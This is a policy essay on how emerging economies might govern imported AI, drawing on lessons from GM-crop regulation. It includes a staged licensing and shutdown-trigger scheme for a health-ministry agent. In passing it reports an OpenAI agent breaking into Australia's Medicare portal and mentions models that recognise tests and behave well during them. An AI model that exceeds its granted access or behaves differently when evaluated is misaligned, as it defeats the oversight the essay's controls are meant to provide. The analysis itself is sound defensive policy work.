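India presented its AI governance guidelines at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in February 2026. Their best-known principle is "innovation over restraint". In the committee's wording, it applies only when all other things are equal, so it is little more than a tie-breaker. The key points of the official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), leave out this condition, which makes the principle read as a general preference for innovation.

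By October 2026 the government had changed its position. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days and a key role for industry in regulation, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). On 23 October he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

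On 6 December, the consultation paper from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was a month late. The ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This is a weak reason, since new leading models appear every few months and a consultation paper doesn't commit the government to anything. The ministry could have published the paper and revised it later.

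### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill on 10 December 2024 after dealing with almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The bill would regulate AI systems according to their effect on people's lives and fundamental rights. Vilela, writing for BSB Capital, describes four levels of risk. The bill would ban systems at the highest level, including those that select and attack targets without human intervention and those that predict crimes.

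The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September (summarised in Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). The federal government added a companion bill to create a national system for regulating AI.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still drafting the text and first needed to reach an understanding with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Two weeks later a Chamber committee approved a separate, narrower bill. It would give consumers the right to have a person review an automated decision and would require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

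Brazil's main AI bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November. It would make AI developers pay copyright holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). People and companies are adopting AI during the delay, as farmers adopted GM soybeans while they were still banned, but AI users are not breaking any ban.

### Plans in Africa and Asia

Kenya and Nigeria have relied on existing laws. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, $220 million for breaking data-protection rules. Two months later Kenyan courts let former Facebook moderators go ahead with a $1.6 billion claim under labour law. Both cases, which the Tony Blair Institute cites, show that a country can apply its laws to a foreign technology company with users or workers there, but neither concerned what an AI model might do.

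Kenya launched its AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. The draft had called for comprehensive AI rules. The African Union's strategy also only makes recommendations, which are that governments assess AI's ethical effects, amend existing laws such as those on data protection, and write national rules based on risk.

Bangladesh's policy is much more elaborate. It proposes seven regulatory bodies, a national language model and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026). Indonesia's strategy covers five sectors and runs to 2045.

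### China builds its own

China is in a different position because its companies build advanced AI and release many of the leading open-weight models that other countries use. Its officials can therefore set conditions before a model comes out. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must control its content, and many must pass a security assessment. The rules do not cover services unavailable to the public there.

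A clinic in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese AI model relies on whatever testing the developer chose to do or had to do for the Chinese market. Chinese regulators have no duty to consider the clinic's patients, just as American regulators had no duty to consider Brazilian rivers when they reviewed glyphosate-tolerant soybeans.

### The case for light rules

Governments that favour light rules mostly point to economic growth. India's committee expects wide use of AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and sees particular promise in voice services in people's own languages. The Tony Blair Institute cites a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, little of it in developing countries. A government that believes this forecast will worry that each year of delay puts it further behind.

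Dependence on foreign models is another concern. The IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, wrote in the foreword to India's guidelines that a few global players hold most of the computing power, data and models. In response, India was offering researchers and startups subsidised access to more than 38,000 specialised chips by August 2025, and supporting four startups that are building Indian models. Strict rules could hurt those startups more than Google or OpenAI, which can afford large legal departments.

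But fear of dependence can also justify stricter rules for foreign suppliers, as when China kept foreign companies from growing GM food and feed crops. Vietnam offers AI companies its highest level of investment incentives, but it also requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure.

Governments also fear scaring off investors. A critic in the Brazilian business newspaper Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that the country's AI bill, which is supposed to provide legal certainty, could instead create uncertainty. Supporters of regulation answer that clear rules attract investment. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) cites British financial technology as an example, and the Tony Blair Institute cites studies that link reliable contract enforcement to foreign investment.

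The evidence that regulation attracts investment is weak, and so is the evidence that it drives investment away. Contract enforcement helps almost every investor, while a licensing rule adds costs, so we can learn little about AI licences from studies of contract enforcement. Britain had a large financial industry before it wrote rules for financial technology, so the rules may not explain the investment there. India's withdrawal of its approval rule shows that companies can press a government to back down, but not that they would have left if the rule had stayed.

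### The case for more

Supporters of stricter rules mostly worry about harms that are already happening. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that without regulation AI would reproduce existing discrimination in society. Chowdhury and Das mention biased credit decisions, faked images used to abuse women, and police use of facial recognition without legal authority.

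Some harms depend on local conditions, so a foreign developer may never think of them. India's committee gives the example of AI that reads medical scans, which someone could use to learn the sex of a foetus and abort it if it is a girl, a practice India has tried for decades to prevent. The committee therefore suggests reviewing the law on prenatal tests.

Few of these arguments concern severe harm, and India's method could easily miss it. The committee wanted to assess risks using "empirical evidence of harm", which works for faked images because they have identifiable victims. But for an attack on a power grid or loss of control over an AI system, that evidence would come only after the damage. Vaishnaw's statement in October suggests that the government no longer thinks it can wait for such evidence, though his proposed law may still focus on everyday harms.

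### Can they enforce what they write?

Chowdhury and Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, argue that governments are copying European rules without the institutions to apply them. The European Union's AI Office has about 140 staff, while Bangladesh's proposed national data authority will probably start with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning.

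Funding is also short. Rwanda estimated that its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, but it had raised $1.2 million by 2023, less than 2 percent. The offices that Ghana and Rwanda planned for responsible AI were not operating in April 2026. In the AGILE Index, which covers 40 countries, high-income countries score more than 40 percentage points higher than middle-income ones on the ability to implement regulation.

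These facts support a narrower conclusion than the article's title suggests. Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia have written AI policies and strategies but no AI laws that they could fail to enforce. The Rwandan figure dates from the year the government approved its policy, and the government may have raised more since. The EU is struggling too. After an August 2025 deadline had passed, only eight of its 27 member states had formally named their enforcement bodies.

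Other evidence supports the worry about skills. India's committee admitted that officials and regulators "often do not have the technical grounding" to judge AI purchases or manage the risks, even though India has far more engineers than Rwanda. Brookings found that many Latin American countries lack the expertise to audit AI systems. A weak regulator can also do harm by making people think they are protected, as the thin monitoring of GM crops in the Philippines risked doing.

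Outsiders have also helped to write the plans. Germany's development agency worked with Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh, just as German aid had supported the African Union's work on biosafety. Google, which sells cloud services, put $2.1 million into developing Nigeria's strategy, which followed a Google report that recommended using cloud services first. Nigeria may have needed cloud computing anyway, but the advice should have come from someone who wasn't selling cloud services.

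### What an importing country controls

Even a country that builds no advanced AI has some powers over how people use it.

| Power | What a government can do | Where the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Buy only systems that pass its tests, and require records and incident reports | Private buyers can ignore the conditions |
| Licences for hospitals, banks and power grids | Decide which tasks AI may do and who must be able to overrule it | Businesses without a licence are outside the rules |
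| Data centres | Inspect those at home, keep essential services on them and set terms for foreign companies that use them | People can use servers abroad |
| Liability | Make those who deploy AI pay for the damage | A foreign developer may have no assets in the country |
| Market access | Require a local representative, fine a company or suspend its service | A downloaded model keeps working without its developer |

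Licences are probably the most useful of these powers, because the regulators already exist. India's central bank supervises banks whether or not they use AI, and it knows what happens when a payment system fails. It doesn't need to understand how an AI model works to require a bank to keep a manual backup.

Foreign developers are harder to hold liable. Under Vietnam's law, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must compensate the victim. The organisation can then seek repayment from the developer, "subject to any agreement between the parties". A large AI company can write that agreement to exclude repayment, and a provincial hospital has little power to negotiate. The rule helps patients, who can sue a local hospital, but it may give the foreign developer little reason to make its model safer.

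An importing country doesn't decide how a company trains a model, what dangerous skills the model is allowed to have, or when the company releases it. Vietnam can require a local contact for high-risk foreign systems. But its law applies to organisations taking part in AI activities in Vietnam, so it probably would not cover a company whose internal agent broke into a Vietnamese government website from abroad, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

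Under Vietnam's law, AI providers don't have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters when they account for their systems. Inspectors investigating an incident can ask for training data and logs, subject to intellectual-property law, but a foreign company might refuse or leave the market. If a model is open-weight, local scientists can examine its parameters themselves.

International talks give importing countries only limited influence over how AI models are trained and released, because many of these countries don't take part. According to the Tony Blair Institute, 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them.

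## Which parts of GM crop regulation could emerging economies use for AI?

A government that has no say in how a foreign company trains its AI models can still decide how hospitals, banks and ministries use them. Many emerging economies have already tried to control the use of a foreign technology, through permits and committees for GM crops, with uneven results. *Strengthening regulatory capacity for gene drives in Africa* (Glover, Akinbo and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by staff of the African Union's development agency, reports that 49 of the Union's members had ratified the Cartagena Protocol by 2018, but only 12 had passed biosafety laws. Seven arrangements explain much of the difference between the GM cases that went well and those that went badly, and each has an equivalent for AI.

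### Staged release

Bangladesh gave Bt brinjal to 20 farmers first, so it could have stopped the programme easily. With AI, a government can limit how many places use a system, which tasks it does and what it does without a person's approval. It should relax these limits one at a time. If a ministry adds 500 clinics and a new task in the same month, it won't know which caused a rise in errors.

A country can begin AI pilots before it has an AI law, just as Ghana, Uganda and Nigeria ran field trials of GM crops under existing rules or interim guidelines. Glover, Akinbo and colleagues report that Ghana and Nigeria later moved their experienced staff into new biosafety agencies, while Kenya and South Africa made no such effort and lost time. The officials who run a country's first AI pilots should likewise staff its AI regulator. Requirements should also fit a project's stage. Some biosafety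 rules require a full environmental assessment before a short field trial, when the data for that assessment do not yet exist.

Staged release works less well for AI than for GM crops because the product changes. The gene in Bt brinjal stays the same from year to year, but a developer can replace the model behind an AI service overnight, and the pilot's results then describe a model no longer in use. A permit should therefore name the version of the model. Small pilots also miss harm that appears only when millions of people use a system.

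### An expert committee that does some of its own tests

India's GEAC had no laboratory, and its co-chairman led the review of Bt brinjal. Such decisions are hard to trust even when they are right. Wolf (2022), in *Public Trust and Biotech Innovation*, argues that regulators earn trust only if they manage risk fairly and effectively, rely on science, tell the truth, work in the open and respond to the public. Wolf applies these tests to a 2020 American rule that let developers decide whether some gene-edited crops were exempt from review. Officials expected that only about 1 percent of engineered plants might need regulation after an initial review. A federal court struck the rule down in 2024.

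Wolf also describes a loophole in that rule. A developer could make several small changes one after another, each exempt, and end up with a plant that would have needed review if the changes had been made all at once. AI developers could do the same with a series of minor updates. An AI committee should therefore compare each new version with the last one it reviewed, however many updates came in between.

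The committee should publish its results and its members' income from AI companies. It should also keep a private set of test cases in the country's own languages, taken from local clinics, courts or banks. Running a few thousand cases takes hours, compared with a season for a field trial. Staff are the scarce resource, since Glover, Akinbo and colleagues found that small operating budgets were the most common constraint on biosafety offices.

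Private test cases can reveal a model's poor Hausa or bad medical advice, but they are unlikely to catch a model that recognises a test and behaves well during it. To test for dangerous skills, a small country has to rely on specialist bodies such as Britain's AISI. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave a small country with nobody to appoint to a review committee, because its few AI specialists may work for the foreign companies under review. It could appoint members from neighbouring countries instead.

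### Written reasons when a minister overrules the committee

Ramesh explained his moratorium on Bt brinjal at length, while Kenya's Cabinet ended its ban on GM food without publishing the report it relied on. Ramesh's openness let scientists find his mistakes, but it didn't lead to a new decision. A better rule would require a minister who blocks an AI system that the committee supported to respond to the committee's findings, say whether the objection concerns safety or something else, such as jobs or dependence on a foreign supplier, and set a date for deciding again. The same rule should apply to a minister who approves a system that the committee advised against.

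The rule would often not apply to AI, because a hospital can buy AI software without asking any committee, whereas farmers could not legally plant a GM crop until somebody approved it. To make it apply, governments would have to require the committee's advice for large public purchases and for uses that need a licence. Publishing a weakness in a power grid's software would also help attackers, so the minister could give the full reasons to the national auditor immediately and publish them after the repair.

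### Moratoria that end

Argentina set a specific condition for ending the wait on HB4 wheat, and the wait lasted 19 months. Peru's moratorium had an end date but no such condition, and Congress extended it to 2035. A useful moratorium needs an end date, a specific condition for lifting it, and money to collect the evidence.

Suppose a government suspends for one year the use of AI agents to control its power grid. The order could require the grid company to show that its staff can run the network by hand for three days, and require an outside team to try to hijack the agent. The suspension would lapse at the end of the year unless the regulator published a new reason to keep it. A moratorium that pays for no tests is unlikely to raise the chance of detecting harm by the 15 percentage points a year that justified waiting in the worked example.

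Evidence about a particular model goes out of date when the next one appears, so the conditions for lifting a restriction should concern things that last, such as whether staff can take over from the system. Letting a restriction expire automatically would be reckless where a failure could kill thousands of people and no convincing test exists. In such cases, the government should have to decide on the end date whether to lift or extend the restriction.

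### A legal route to the technology

When regulators in China were asked to approve Bt cotton varieties, they found that farmers were already growing nearly all of them, according to the African Biosafety Network of Expertise. Office workers also use AI tools before anyone has approved them. In March 2025, someone put data from a housing programme in the Australian state of New South Wales into ChatGPT without permission, according to the AI Incident Database. According to Digital Watch's *Thousands affected by AI-linked data breach in New South Wales*, the file held more than 12,000 records, including health data, and the breach may affect up to 3,000 people, though investigators had found no sign that outsiders had seen the data.

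The state responded by tightening its rules on unauthorised AI. It would probably do more good if it also gave staff an approved tool that is about as easy to use as the unauthorised ones, keeps data under government control and records how people use it. Staff who admit to using other tools should not be punished, because the ministry needs to know what they were missing.

An approved tool also has to stay good enough that people keep using it. Indian farmers could buy legal Bt cotton and still turned to illegal seed, because it saved them weeding. If the official tool is a year behind, many staff will go back to unapproved ones on their phones. Offering a legal tool won't stop criminals, who want a model without safeguards.

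### Regional review for small countries

During southern Africa's 2002 drought, neighbouring countries took opposite positions on the same American maize. If one country approves a GM crop, ordinary border trade can carry it into the next, as the African Centre for Technology Studies' *RABESA workshop report* points out. COMESA, a trade bloc that then had 19 members from Egypt to Zimbabwe, adopted a common policy in February 2014, thirteen years after its ministers first raised the problem. *Progress and challenges for implementation of the Common Market...* (2015) describes how the policy should work. A regional panel of experts writes an opinion on a crop's risks to health, biodiversity and the environment, and each government then decides for itself. National authorities remain responsible for laboratory work, field trials, labelling and liability.

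The African Centre for Biodiversity complained in 2012 that the drafters had shut out civil society and were serving the trade interests of the United States, which paid for much of the work. The 2015 article lists civil society among the groups consulted, but it was written by people from the organisations that ran the process, including ISAAA. Members' own laws proved a bigger obstacle. By 2018 some of these laws had made the common policy impossible to apply, according to Glover, Akinbo and colleagues.

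West Africa went further, at least in its written rules. Ministers of the regional bloc ECOWAS approved a draft law in May 2019, which Nigeria's representative said would help less capable members (ECOWAS, 2019). Sylla (2020), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, still described it as a pending draft in November 2020, although the regulation's number dates it to that September. The regulation lets members recognise one another's safety assessments as equivalent and sets up a regional authority and two committees, according to Dolapo, Onyeaka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Consumer Perceptions and Safety of Genetically Modified Foods in Africa*. This could help countries like Togo, whose government told the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, that it does not regularly assess GM food or monitor imports for traces of unapproved GM crops. But the bloc was still adopting the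 detailed rules when Togo reported, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the bloc in 2025.

An earlier West African project shows how such schemes can fail. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion and Results Report* (2015), the $9.3 million project began in 2008 and was meant to have a regional system reviewing applications by 2012. In 2011 it reduced its goal to a draft of the system. It equipped eight national laboratories and trained 84 researchers. But when it ended, the main reference laboratory was not working, nobody had reviewed an application, and the planned monitoring body did not exist. The Bank rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory".

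Joint review has worked better for medicines than for GM crops. In 2012, East African countries began a joint programme in which they assess a medicine together and then approve it nationally, and Glover, Akinbo and colleagues report that this is much faster. Medicine companies had a steady supply of products to submit, while participants at an FAO meeting on regional biosafety rules listed the lack of a GM product to test the system among the obstacles. AI companies also have a steady supply of products. A regional panel could start by testing one widely used health assistant in Swahili, Amharic and French, then publish the results for members to use. Kenya, Uganda and Zambia began sharing their work on GM food safety on a similarly small scale, in a project described by the FAO.

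COMESA's model, in which countries receive a joint opinion that each can still reject, is safer than automatic recognition, in which one country's approval opens every market. Suppose each of five countries independently has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious fault in an AI system. Under automatic recognition, a developer who applied in all five would get the faulty system approved 83 percent of the time. If the joint review were as likely to miss the fault as a single country, it would do so only 30 percent of the time. To be useful for AI, though, the joint review must take only weeks.

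### Monitoring and incident reports

Philippine regulators inspected Bt maize fields for resistant insects but did not track anyone's health, and Brazil's monitoring of GM soybeans did not cover rivers. In both countries, reviewers had decided in advance where harm would appear. An AI regulator can catch some unexpected harms by introducing a system in one district at a time and comparing general outcomes, such as deaths, complaints and unpaid benefits, with those in districts that do not have it yet.

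Governments also need to hear about incidents that others discover. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and New South Wales took almost seven months to disclose its ChatGPT leak. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency may gain the power to make outside organisations quickly disclose breaches involving government identity numbers.

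A government could write a similar duty into contracts and data-centre permits, requiring a first notice within three days of discovery. Under this rule, notice of the Medicare breach would have arrived at least 26 days sooner. Each country would also need a contact point with staff on duty, since OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public.

A duty to report breaches is useless if the developer doesn't notice them, and a developer can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. A small country may also be unable to punish a foreign company that fails to report.

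### A health ministry and an AI agent

Suppose a company offers a health ministry an AI agent that books appointments, files test results and updates patient records. The ministry has to decide whether the agent may act on the records by itself.

The ministry first measures how often its own clerks make harmful errors, such as filing a result under the wrong patient, and finds three in every 10,000 changes. It hopes the agent will make one. With 200,000 changes a day across the country, that would mean 20 harmful errors a day instead of 60.

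| Stage | What the agent may do | Where | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, 1 month | Work on old records without names | No clinics | No harmful error in 3,000 changes, in all the main languages |
| Drafting, 3 months | Propose changes that a nurse accepts or rejects | 5 clinics | Nurses catch nine in ten errors that the ministry plants |
| Limited action, 6 months | Make routine changes alone | 50 clinics | At most 4 harmful errors in 30,000 checked changes |
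| National use | The same, but a clinician approves changes to medicines and allergies | All clinics that can still work without it | The licence ends after two years unless the ministry renews it |

The planted errors show whether nurses read the agent's proposals or just click "accept". With a limit of 4 errors in 30,000 changes, an agent no better than the clerks would pass only about 5 percent of the time, while one that makes an error in every 10,000 changes would pass about 82 percent of the time. Checking all 30,000 changes at two minutes each would take one person about half a year.

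Once the agent is in national use, the ministry checks 3,000 randomly chosen changes a week. The ministry and the company agree in advance on the conditions for stopping the agent.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent enters a system or record without permission | It loses access everywhere within the hour |
| Three or more harmful errors in a weekly sample | It goes back to drafting for nurses |
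| The developer changes the model | The new version repeats the test and a month of drafting |
| A clinic cannot manage its quarterly day without the agent | The clinic gets no new AI tasks until it can |
| The developer reports an incident late | The agent gets no new tasks, and a second offence ends the contract |

If the agent keeps to one error in 10,000, the weekly sample will raise a false alarm about once in five years. If its error rate rises tenfold, the sample has an 82 percent chance of revealing this within two weeks. One named official should have the power to stop the agent nationally, and every clinic should be able to switch it off. The ministry also needs a log that lets it reverse the agent's changes. It can keep the version it tested if the model is open-weight, but the contract for a closed model has to guarantee that the old version stays available while the new one is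 being tested.

### Harms that arrive from abroad

A staged licence would not have protected Australia from OpenAI's agent, because no Australian office had approved its entry. GM regulation covers this kind of accident in Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol, which requires a government that learns of an accidental release to notify any country the release may seriously affect. An AI treaty could copy this duty almost word for word. But the United States, the largest grower of GM crops, never joined the Protocol, and an AI treaty without the United States would leave out most of the leading AI developers.

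Emerging economies can ask developers for the same thing directly, and they would do better to ask together. COMESA's members had more than 440 million people in 2015. A bloc of that size could put the same terms into every public contract, including prompt notice of incidents, a warning before the release of a model with much stronger hacking skills, and help with repairing public systems. The warning may be the most valuable of these, because open-weight models catch up within a few months and a poor country's hospitals need longer than that to update their software. But each member could attract a data centre by dropping the terms, and the members have no leverage over a company that sells nothing in the region.

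Shared testing gives these countries something to offer in return. Developers and AISI know much more about dangerous skills, but Kenyan or Filipino testers can check whether a model's safeguards hold in Swahili or Tagalog. These checks matter to every country, because an attacker can write in any language.

Most emerging economies have little say in international agreements on AI, but they had some over GM crops. Together with the European Union, most developing countries kept the grain exporters from giving trade law priority in the Cartagena Protocol. They could try to influence the 2026 proposals to slow AI development in the same way. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,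 Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The calculation favours a delay if all developers wait. With the numbers from the worked example, a 90-day joint wait is worthwhile if it adds about four percentage points to the chance of catching a harmful technology in time. The actual loss to a poor country would probably be smaller, since its people could go on using existing models. But the benefit depends on China's developers waiting too, and neither proposal gives emerging economies a vote. They could support a wait on condition that they keep access to existing models, see the test results and take part in government decisions about how long it lasts. Without these conditions, rich countries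 could use the wait to keep the best models for themselves.

### Too cautious for poor countries?

Critics can object that the health ministry's timetable is too slow. If the agent is as good as the ministry hopes, an immediate national launch would prevent about 12,000 harmful errors that would occur during the ten months of stages. If the agent were ten times worse than that, an immediate launch would cause about 140 extra errors a day, and the weekly checks would probably reveal the problem within two weeks, after about 2,000 extra errors. For visible mistakes that staff can correct, a quick launch with good monitoring may therefore be better than a long pilot. A long pilot is easier to justify for rarer and worse failures, such as an attacker using the agent to copy or alter every patient's record. It also gives the ministry time to build the monitoring, which the Philippines never properly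 built for GM maize.

Africa's experience with GM crops doesn't show that lighter rules alone bring the benefits. Rock and colleagues note that Africa had under 2 percent of the world's GM crop area in 2019, and 0.3 percent excluding South Africa. They attribute this partly to expensive inputs, donors' priorities and seed that did not suit small farms. Likewise, an AI assistant that works badly in Hausa would serve Nigerian clinics poorly under any rules.

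Poor countries should nevertheless start with only a few of the seven arrangements. Most uses of AI, such as translating a letter or planning a lesson, need no approval. A government with a few qualified officials could begin with an approved AI tool for its staff, a contact point for reporting incidents and standard terms for public contracts. It could reserve committees and formal licences for uses that might kill people or shut down essential services.

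### Too weak for a catastrophe?

The opposite criticism is that GM regulators learned by trial and error, which is unsuitable for a disaster that kills millions. Accident records provide very little evidence about rare events. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 1 percent a year. Piloting an AI model in 50 clinics would not show whether it would help someone design a virus, and stopping the pilot would not stop that person.

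This criticism is right about the seven arrangements. Protection against such a disaster has to come mainly from testing models before release, storing their weights securely and having the power to halt their training. For now, the United States and China mostly control these measures. Stricter rules on AI in its clinics would give an emerging economy almost no protection against a pandemic. It would get more protection for its money from disease surveillance, offline copies of hospital records and staff who can run essential services by hand, which would also help in disasters unrelated to AI.
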